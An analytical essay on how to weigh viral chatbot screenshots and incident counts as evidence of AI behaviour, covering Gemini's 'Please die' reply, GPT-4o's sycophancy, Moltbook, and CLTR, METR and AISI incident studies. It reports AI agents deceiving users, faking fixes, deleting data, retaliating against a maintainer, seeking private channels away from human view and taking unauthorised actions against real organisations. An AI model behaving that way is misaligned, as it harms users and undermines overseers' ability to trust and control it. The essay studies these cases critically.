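When screenshots of a Gemini chat circulated in November 2024, a share link settled much of what had remained uncertain about the AI Overviews screenshots. Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the problems of ageing adults when it called him "a burden on society" and ended its reply with "Please die. Please." The AI Incident Database's *Incident 845* dates the reply to 13 November. The Australian magazine Information Age reported that his sister posted the screenshots on Reddit with a working link to the chat.

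Anyone could now read the conversation on Google's own site. Vice read it and found nothing leading up to the outburst. Google did not dispute the text either, so the claim that the chatbot had produced it was true. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that Google called the reply an example of the "non-sensical responses" that language models sometimes give, and said the reply had violated its policies and it had acted to prevent similar ones.

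Some people then suspected a malicious instruction in an uploaded document or a Gem, according to MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die*. The link might not show such an instruction. Reddy told CBS News that he had done nothing to provoke the reply, and Google did not answer the network's questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into writing such a reply.

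There is some evidence against the Gem theory. According to Google's help page, visitors can continue a shared chat unless a Gem produced it. Google said in a statement printed in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* that it was working to disable "further sharing or continuation of this conversation". If the help page's rule already applied in November 2024, and visitors could in fact continue the chat, Reddy had not used a Gem. This doesn't rule out an uploaded document, but nobody produced any evidence of one.

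The link couldn't show how often Gemini writes such things. Google called the reply "an isolated incident specific to this conversation", while Reddy's sister said that some people who understood the technology had claimed "this kind of thing happens all the time". Neither gave a count. Two days after the original reply, a user on X posted screenshots of more hostile drafts, which PPC Land reported. In one, Gemini answered "But I don't want to" by writing that it would be best for everyone if the user died. If these came from continuing the shared chat, they suggest that the earlier messages made hostility likely, but they don't show how often an ordinary homework session turns hostile. Closing the chat may have protected users, as Google intended, but it also removed the most direct way for outsiders to test the reply.

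### Moltbook

A link to a web page is only as reliable as the site's control over who can write there. Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to act on a person's behalf. People were only supposed to watch. Within days, people shared screenshots of agents founding a religion, denouncing humanity and asking for private channels that people couldn't read.

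Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, traced the three most viral screenshots about private communication. He wrote, in a post quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*, that two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) wrote more cautiously that the missing post "may have never existed". That caution is sensible because a post can disappear after someone takes a screenshot of it.

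Even a post that anyone could look up on Moltbook was weak evidence of what an AI agent had written. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found he could pose as any agent and rewrite any existing post. The site claimed more than 1.6 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, and Nagli had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

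Even when an agent really did write a post, a person's unseen prompting may have shaped it, just as hidden custom instructions can shape a ChatGPT reply. The AI researcher Dhruv Batra told Kahn (2026, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*) that it was unclear how much prompting lay behind particular Moltbook posts. In *On Moltbook*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's verdict that the bots' posts were "more puppetry than autonomy".

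Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the puppets from the rest by their timing. Agents built with OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

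Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours have the same average but give a value above 1. Li treated values under 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values over 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15 per cent fell in the autonomous group and 55 per cent in the human-influenced one. Li also traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

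The method is clever, but its labels are uncertain because an unreliable computer can also make an agent post irregularly. Li checked the timing against two other possible signs of human involvement, the content of the posts and the profiles of the agents' owners, and found no significant association with either. Li takes this to mean that the signs capture different kinds of influence, but it could equally mean that irregular timing is a poor guide to who was in control. Stewart's tracing of individual posts is better evidence about the screenshots he examined, though it covers only three.

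Suspicion can also go too far. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* describes an agent's story about the previous year that looked invented, since the agent software had come out only at the end of December. Another participant then found a matching Reddit post that the agent's owner had written months before Moltbook existed. The old post is good evidence that the events took place, but it can't show whether the agent chose to tell the story or its owner asked it to.

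## Allowing for how an example was selected

A genuine and complete screenshot proves that a behaviour happened at least once, but captions usually imply that it is common. A screenshot reaches strangers only if somebody notices the reply and thinks it worth posting, and other people pass it on. This filtering is called selection. When a chatbot gives billions of replies, selection can bring an extremely rare fault to the attention of many people.

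### One viral example

Let *N* be the number of replies a chatbot gives in some period, *p* the rate at which it gives a certain kind of bad reply, and *s* the chance that someone posts a given bad reply and it spreads. Any one reply then has a chance of *p* × *s* of becoming a viral example. The chance that none of the *N* replies does so is (1 − *ps*)ᴺ, if they are independent. For very small values of *ps* this is almost exactly exp(−*Nps*), so:

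chance of at least one viral example = 1 − exp(−*Nps*)

The product *Nps* is also the expected number of viral examples. Suppose a chatbot gives a billion replies a day for 30 days, and one bad reply in 1,000 goes viral (both figures are invented).

| Rate of the bad reply | Bad replies in 30 days | Viral examples expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 0.03 | 3% |
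| 1 in 100 million | 300 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1 in 10 million | 3,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 million | 3,000 | practically 100% |

The last two rates differ a thousandfold, but a viral example is nearly certain at either, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05. A reader who thought the two rates equally likely before seeing the screenshot should afterwards give the higher one a 51 per cent chance.

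The example does provide decent evidence against the claim that the behaviour practically never happens, because it is about 32 times as likely to appear at a rate of one in 10 million as at one in a billion. But people rarely argue about rates that low.

The value of *s* depends on the reply. A declaration of love to a journalist spreads much more easily than a wrong train time. If only one bad reply in 100,000 went viral, the chance of seeing an example would drop to 3 per cent if the fault rate were one in 10 million, but seeing one would still be practically certain if the rate were one in 10,000. The likelihood ratio would then be about 34. A boring mistake that goes viral is therefore better evidence of a common fault than a spectacular one that does.

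### Counts and first tries

Counting separate cases distinguishes the two rates much better than knowing that one case exists. In the example above, the expected number of viral cases is about three at the lower rate and 3,000 at the higher. Finding 20 would almost rule out the lower rate, if the guess about *s* is roughly right.

The cases have to be independent, though. A hundred accounts reposting one screenshot count as one case. The count depends as much on *s* as on *p*, and *s* can change quickly. Once a fault is in the news, people look for it and reporters ask for more examples, so the number of posts may rise tenfold even if the model hasn't changed.

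A reader's own first try doesn't have this problem, because she would have seen the result whatever it was. If she gets the bad reply, the likelihood ratio between a rate of one in 10,000 and one in 10 million is the full 1,000. But she almost certainly won't get it at either rate, so a single try is more useful for testing claims that a behaviour is common. Suppose a caption implies that a chatbot insults people half the times they ask for a recipe, and the alternative is one time in 10,000. An insult on her first try multiplies the odds that the caption is right by 5,000. A normal reply halves those odds, and five normal replies in separate chats divide them by 32.

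Her attempt has to resemble the use in dispute. Flattery, for example, tends to build up over a conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in eight recent models, found that 94 per cent of the failures it cited, and 99 per cent of the most severe ones, came after the first reply.

If she gets the insult and posts it, her first try becomes selected evidence for everyone else, because her followers can't tell how many other people tried the same thing, got a recipe and said nothing.

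### Retries that the post leaves out

One person can generate many answers and post only one of them. Most chatbots will produce a new answer at the press of a button, and a screenshot doesn't show how many tries it took, which the person posting it may not mention. A behaviour that occurs in 2 per cent of replies has a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 tries (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

Suppose people disagree over whether a chatbot gives a certain bad reply 2 per cent or 20 per cent of the time. A screenshot of that reply favours the higher rate by 10 to 1 if the poster tried only once. If the poster was willing to try up to 50 times, it favours the higher rate by only about 1.6 to 1, because the poster would probably have got the screenshot at either rate.

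Defenders of a chatbot can use the same trick. Even if the chatbot gives a bad answer 90 per cent of the time, ten tries have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one good answer to post as a rebuttal. The remedy in both cases is to ask how many tries there were and what happened in the others. A report that something happened once in 50 tries is useful, even though the test is small.

### Evidence that somebody has filtered

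Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, illustrates the general problem behind these cases with a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law allows him to make only true statements, but he needn't tell the buyer everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely to have one. If the buyer treats each fact he mentions as though she had come across it herself, he can get her to pay almost any price.

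LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence*, a page on the forum where Yudkowsky published the essay, defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. The page also lists a 2019 essay by Zack Davis on selective reporting, whose title puts the problem neatly: *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. The buyer's defence, in a summary that MinibearRex (2011) reposted, is to consider "what they could have told you but didn't". In terms of the likelihood ratio, she should ask about the showing as well as the fact:

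weight of the evidence = chance of being shown this if the claim is true ÷ chance of being shown this if it is false

For instance, a critic posts five fawning replies from a chatbot, and the question is whether it fawns in half of its replies or in a quarter. Depending on how the critic chose them, the same five replies can point either way:

- If the critic asked five questions and posted all the answers, the replies favour the higher rate by 32 to 1.
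- If the critic asked 20 questions and had decided to post five fawning replies if there were that many, they favour it by only 1.7 to 1.
- If the critic asked 20 and would have posted every fawning reply, the other 15 must have been fine, and the evidence favours the *lower* rate by about 14 to 1.

Readers seldom know which of these happened. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* also raises a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment of such evidence. For screenshots, a rough answer is usually enough, and readers can reach one by guessing how many replies the poster had to choose from and what the poster would have done with the dull ones.

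### Failures that nobody posts

Selection can also make a problem look smaller than it is. If users don't notice a fault, *s* is zero, and the fault could affect one reply in ten without producing any posts. For example, if a chatbot leaves an important clause out of a contract summary, the user may still be satisfied with it. Other failures are too dull to share, or happen in conversations people want to keep private, such as those about illness or marriage.

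Sycophancy is especially likely to go unreported because it is pleasant. Someone told that they are right about their marriage, for example, has little reason to complain online. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study that used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The study found it in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

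Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments and found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies. Even this study could only cover people who had recognised sycophancy and written about it.

What people choose to post also changes over time. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest Reddit forum about ChatGPT, treating them as a record of what users found "worth posting about". Posts about uses such as programming became a smaller share of the forum while ChatGPT kept growing. The most likely reasons are that these uses were no longer novel or that people had moved to specialised forums.

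In the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5 per cent of the complaints on the forum involved emotional support or attachment, although such uses made up under 2 per cent of the total in OpenAI's usage data. Dai and colleagues take the gap as some evidence of how much the change affected these users. It could also mean that attached users post more readily than people who use ChatGPT for spreadsheets. Both are probably true, and the forum data aren't enough to separate the two effects.

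Selection can also bias different collections in different directions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), which studied chatbot screenshots on Reddit, warns that its sample over-represents extreme exchanges because people had picked out sensational snippets. *ShareChat* (2025), which collected conversations from public share links, warns that people who share a whole conversation probably choose ones they consider appropriate or valuable. A researcher could therefore find chatbots alarming in the first collection and helpful in the second even if the chatbots were identical.

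### How medicine uses voluntary reports

Drug regulators have long worked with this kind of evidence. After a drug goes on sale, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects, and regulators search the reports for patterns that deserve investigation. Regulators can find a danger this way that the trials missed, but they can't tell from the reports how common it is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

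The share of cases that go unreported is usually large. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a systematic review that found under-reporting as high as 94 per cent. Even severe reactions can go unreported. Of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, only 4 per cent reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6 per cent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had their reactions reported. Comparing raw report counts from the two places could therefore misstate the relative number of cases by a factor of about 18.

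The share can also change over time. According to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, it may depend on how new a drug is, on media attention and on changes in the law, and nobody can work out how much each contributes. Similarly, for chatbots, Dai and colleagues counted about 700 posts a day in the week after GPT-5's release, compared with an average of 125 over the three years. A model that was no worse than its predecessor might still have attracted a record number of complaints that week.

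To estimate how much goes unreported, researchers need a second source that doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared voluntary reports of adverse drug reactions per 10,000 daily doses sold with the reactions found per 10,000 doses in a study that actively monitored patients. For a chatbot, researchers could similarly compare the number of posts about a fault with its rate in a random sample of conversations.

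In Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry, and Ramos, a student, call for continuous surveillance of chatbots and public reporting of harms, on the model of drug regulation. They searched news and academic databases and found examples of chatbots encouraging suicide, delusions and eating disorders, but they acknowledge that their collection is "necessarily anecdotal", which shows why such surveillance is needed.

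The collection is useful as a list of signals, but it mixes harm to real people with stress tests, including Anthropic's blackmail scenario. The report also distorts a case by describing a chatbot as agreeing with a student that he was a "burden on society", when Gemini had introduced the phrase itself during a homework chat.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best argument for taking anecdotes seriously comes from ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Almost at once, users began complaining that ChatGPT now praised whatever they wrote.

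Users' examples spread widely. CNN (2025) reported that one user told ChatGPT they had stopped taking their medication and gone on a "spiritual awakening journey", and it answered, "I am so proud of you." Another described diverting a trolley to save a toaster, sacrificing some cows and cats. ChatGPT replied that the user had "prioritized what mattered most" to them "in the moment". Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to praise someone for getting angry at a person who had asked for directions. Another user asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT said the idea "has potential".

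Each of these examples was poor evidence of a change on its own. The toaster and cereal questions were jokes, and OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on the medication case. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a few such replies would probably have turned up without any update. But a burst of complaints about the same fault, within days of a known update, was much harder to explain unless the update had changed how ChatGPT behaved.

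*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary on the episode, includes one of the better pieces of evidence. It quotes Connor Leahy, a prominent voice on AI risk, who said he was suddenly receiving at least ten times as many "universal theories of intelligence and consciousness" a day. Leahy called this purely anecdotal, but he was comparing his own inbox before and after the update, so the way the theories reached him had probably changed less than the number of people writing them.

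By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" but didn't explain how the update had passed testing.

The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), did. Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to a model, and these "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions with other people's, and those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against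 the good results, launched the model, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The good scores didn't contradict the complaints, because neither kind of test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for it in its launch process, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. The A/B test recorded what users preferred, and people often prefer flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model during training, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the model, which had been trained partly on what users liked.

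For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said that people in the A/B test were more likely to return daily to the chosen version. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. The channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal review.

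OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* goes further and proposes giving expert testers a veto unless someone can persuade them. The case for listening to them is strong, but the story of their unease is itself a selected example that became public because they turned out to be right. OpenAI doesn't say in either of its accounts how often testers had felt the same about an update that proved harmless, so we can't tell how often a veto would block a harmless update.

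The public complaints had a blind spot too. They caught the sudden change in April, but the problem was older. Altman's own post, which Willison reproduced, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version that OpenAI restored was the one from late March, which was also sycophantic. (*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, instead identifies it as a version from November 2024.)

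In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received warnings that didn't look like complaints. They were a wave of emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt it understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not see how many others were in the same state.

Dai and colleagues found that Reddit posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise soon after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. When they ran a monitoring method over the archive, it detected the increase by October, six months before the uproar. They designed the method with hindsight, and a rise in such posts does not prove harm. But many of the posts were grateful, so someone who counted only complaints would have missed them.

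## Counting what users report and test in public

One post can't show how common a behaviour is, but a careful count of many posts might. The most ambitious attempt is *Scheming in the wild*, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organisation, published in March 2026 with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Tommy Shaffer Shane, Simon Mylius and Hamish Hobbs searched X for evidence of AI models deceiving or disobeying people. They counted 698 incidents over a five-month period, with almost five times as many in the last month as in the first.

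### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "gaslight" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap AI model, instructed to keep anything borderline, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 read the rest, including the text in the screenshots, and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers then merged posts about the same event.

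| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts matching the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Incidents after merging duplicates | 698 | 78% |

The score reflects how good the evidence is and how serious the behaviour looks. Jokes and advertisements get 0, and ordinary errors get 1. A 4 means the behaviour is unusual and the post documents it, but an innocent explanation remains plausible. Posts begin to count at 5, where the worrying explanation has to be more plausible than the innocent one. The evidence at that score may still be partial, the behaviour minor or the post's credibility doubtful. A 7 needs strong evidence of something that would concern a sceptical expert.

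Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74 per cent) scored exactly 5. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. If the grader had scored every incident one point lower, only 182 would have been reported. The prompt given to Claude described scores of 7 to 9 as the ones that should reliably indicate trends, but only 30 incidents scored that high, so the published trend is based mostly on incidents that scored 5.

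The researchers also counted a broader range of incidents than the title suggests. Scheming requires both disobedience and concealment, but an incident needed only one to count as "scheming-related". An agent that deletes the wrong folder and immediately admits it could therefore qualify. The researchers acknowledge that misunderstood instructions may explain the worst data losses better than scheming does.

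### How many of the 698 could be mistakes

To check the grading, the researchers had two experts score the same 52 posts, combined their scores into a consensus, and compared it with scores from nine AI models. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77, the highest of the nine models, so the researchers used it for the study.

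The comparison is biased in Claude's favour, so it doesn't show that Claude grades better than a person. An average of two people's scores is steadier than either person's own, so it is easier to match. The measure also penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a one-point difference counts only one eighty-first as much as a nine-point difference. But one point separates most of the 698 incidents from posts that don't qualify as incidents.

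A bigger problem is that the researchers picked the 52 posts by hand, so that they would include examples of each behaviour as well as posts with none. Among the posts that Claude actually had to grade, only one in 205 scored 5 or more. When real cases are that rare, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose Claude wrongly gave a score of 5 or more to 0.2 per cent of the posts:

183,420 × 0.002 ≈ 367 false reports

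367 ÷ 895 ≈ 41 per cent of the reports that counted

A test on 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and Claude had graded every one correctly, an error rate of 5 per cent would still have been plausible.

The 0.2 per cent is an invented figure, and the true rate may be much lower. Most of the posts were probably easy to dismiss, and Claude was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. Claude still made some mistakes. It was supposed to give 0 to any post without a transcript, but one of the paper's incidents has none. The researchers think that incident is authentic. Another post counted as an incident is a round-up of destructive actions by several companies' agents.

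The study's figures also limit how high the error rate can be. In the first month, only 0.21 per cent of the screened posts became incidents, so a constant error rate can't have been much above 0.2 per cent. At that rate, nearly all of the first month's 65 incidents would be false, compared with about 107 of the last month's 319, so genuine cases would have risen much more than fivefold. A constant rate of grading errors could therefore make the total far too high, but it can't explain the rise.

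Someone could settle much of this by picking 100 of the 698 incidents at random, asking the people who posted them for fuller records, and using the share that hold up to correct the total.

### The rise from 65 to 319

Incidents rose by a factor of 4.9 between the first and last months, which each covered 32 days. To check whether people were simply talking more about AI misbehaviour, the researchers compared this rise with two baselines. Posts that passed the screening rose by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to about 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI together with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The upward trend in incidents remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for both baselines.

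Those baselines measure talk on X, not how much work people were giving to AI agents. A chatbot that only answers questions can't delete anyone's files. During the study, developers released OpenClaw, the software behind Moltbook's agents, and several new models built for programming. The number of people giving an agent access to their email or code could have grown several times over while general complaints about AI grew by a third.

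As with viral examples, the number of reported incidents depends on how much people use the agents, how often the agents misbehave, and how often someone posts the evidence. If use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post a screenshot of a mishap (both invented figures), reported incidents would rise 4.8-fold with no change in how often agents misbehave. A better baseline would be the number of posts with screenshots of the same agents working properly. If those posts had also risen fivefold, there would be little reason to think the agents had got worse.

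The researchers accept most of this. They name wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say that estimating how inclined models are to scheme "would require denominator data". News coverage was less careful. Common Dreams reported that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue", though it also quoted an expert who expected marketing to push people into riskier uses of AI. Riskier uses would increase the number of incidents even if the models stayed the same.

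CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, and its figures for July 2026 show how much a reported trend depends on the starting month. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. Several outlets correctly reported that cases had nearly doubled, but July's average of 9.9 incidents a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. Unless the observatory has changed its method, incidents fell by about half by June and then returned to their earlier level.

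### What the collection is good for

The researchers defend their method by comparing it with the UK's Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines, which is useful even though not every report can be verified. They say their data can prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, suggest hypotheses for experiments, show trends and alert governments to sudden spikes. They also point out that these models were doing real work, so the behaviour can't be a product of an artificial test.

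The first two uses are the best supported, provided that somebody checks the individual case. In the incident that scored 8, for example, an AI agent offered a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, after he rejected it. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner released its system prompt, which did not appear to have been designed to cause such behaviour. One checked case like this is better evidence that agents can retaliate against people than many unchecked screenshots.

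Many of the other examples depend partly on a confession. In one, an AI said it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative", and in another an agent said it had faked a fix "so you'd stop being angry". The fabrications may well be real, but the stated motives are weak evidence of why they happened. Chatbots tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so an angry user who asks why a model lied is likely to get an explanation that accepts the accusation.

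The researchers also argue that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post. They surely missed incidents, but the count still has no denominator. A spike in the count is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that models have become less obedient.

### When many reports come from one event

Several reports support a claim much more strongly than one, but only if they are independent. Suppose each of three posts has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the three posters saw the behaviour separately, the combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If two of them were only sharing the third's screenshot, the ratio stays close to 4.

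Of the 895 posts that scored 5 or more, 112 were about OpenClaw deleting Summer Yue's emails, so a count of posts would have given that one event an eighth of the total. To avoid counting an event more than once, the researchers used software to group posts whose summaries had similar wording, or that described the same product doing the same kind of thing within 60 days. They then reviewed the larger groups by hand and separated six cases of Claude deleting different people's data, which the software had merged.

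The review still missed some duplicates. It split a group of five posts about Replit, an AI programming tool, into five incidents. Two describe the deletion of a production database, two describe the wiping of a codebase, and the fifth is the round-up. The database deletion also appears to be one that Fortune reported in July 2025, three months before the study began. A few mistakes like these hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that a post can appear months after the event it describes.

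News coverage adds more copies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects AI incidents from news stories and uses AI to label them. Its entry *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* treats the whole CLTR study as one incident and lists 15 stories about it, all from 27 and 28 March 2026. The AI labelled 14 of the stories as incidents, meaning that harm had occurred. It labelled the other a "hazard", meaning that harm was only possible, and explained that nobody had reported direct harm.

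So the same research could count as 698 incidents, 15 reports or one incident, depending on whose definition a statistic uses. The 15 stories are all based on the study, so they add almost nothing to its evidence.

Databases can also depend on one another. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses AI to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, so a rise in both is only one piece of evidence. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, wrote that the AI Incident Database added 148 new incident numbers between May and July 2026, but those are the months when editors created the entries, and some of the events happened earlier.

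Each report is worth tracing to its earliest source before it is counted. Two accounts that mention the same user, product and odd detail within a few days of each other probably describe the same event.

### Counts based on fuller records

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a much smaller list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR rates each incident on four-level scales for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception. Claude Opus 4.7 then makes finer distinctions within a level. Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence.

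METR usually knows far more about an incident than CLTR can learn from a screenshot, especially for the 18 incidents from METR's own tests. But its list is no better as a measure of how often incidents happen. METR chose those 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, and three come from an OpenAI blog post. Ranking the companies by these figures would penalise Anthropic for publishing more.

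AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI gave to seven models in July 2026, for a total of 122 runs. Unlike both collections, AISI had complete logs of every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the test and took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Even with complete logs, the choice of unit greatly affects the reported rate. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs but warned that these "were not separate incidents". They formed a few connected episodes, and most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Because one run could contain several actions, the share of runs with at least one was 8 per cent, not the 16 per cent that dividing 19 by 122 would give.

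The rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. But the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. If one agent's actions made later ones more likely, nine affected runs are weaker evidence of a high rate than nine independent ones would be.

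The 8 per cent figure also applies only to AISI's unusual test conditions. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to solve it. AISI therefore says it doesn't yet know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

Reports that covered the test as part of a larger story left out some of those caveats. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) described AISI's findings alongside the observatory's July count, although the observatory collects posts from X. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry about the same count, lists "injury to persons via cyberattacks" among the harms. This probably refers to the AISI test, which injured nobody as far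 as AISI could tell.

### The car-wash question

People can also test chatbots by all asking them the same question. In early 2026 a popular question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. People posted screenshots of chatbots recommending a walk. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* includes one model's answer: "Drive only if you're already in the car and it's unsafe to walk."

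With this kind of crowd test, anyone can try the question in a minute, so nobody has to trust a stranger's screenshot. People also try it on many products and accounts. But you can't work out a failure rate from the posts, because people who got a sensible answer had less reason to share it.

Opper, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, ran the question systematically. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, describes asking 53 models once each, with no system prompt and a forced choice between "walk" and "drive". Only 11 chose to drive. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

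| Right answers out of ten | Number of models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

The screenshots had therefore shown a common failure, and it was wrong to dismiss them as cherry-picked. The overall share of right answers hardly changed with repetition, from 21 per cent in the first round to 20 per cent in the second, although Wunderlich wrote that the results "got worse". But of the 11 models that had passed the first time, only five were right in all ten later runs, and one, Perplexity's Sonar, was wrong in all ten. One try per model was enough to estimate the average across the group, but not to compare individual models reliably.

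Ten tries are still few, since a model that is right three-quarters of the time has a 6 per cent chance of scoring ten out of ten. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't solve the problem, although Wunderlich concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that failed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of them. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, also got no right answers from it in 20 tries with the bare question, but it was right 85 per cent of the time when instructed to set out the situation and the task before answering.

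The software around a model can undo that improvement. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored perfectly over 100 tries when given the same kind of instruction alone, but between 0 and 30 per cent over 20 tries when the instruction was inside the longer prompts of a working product. Two people using the same model in different apps could therefore post opposite answers, both genuine.

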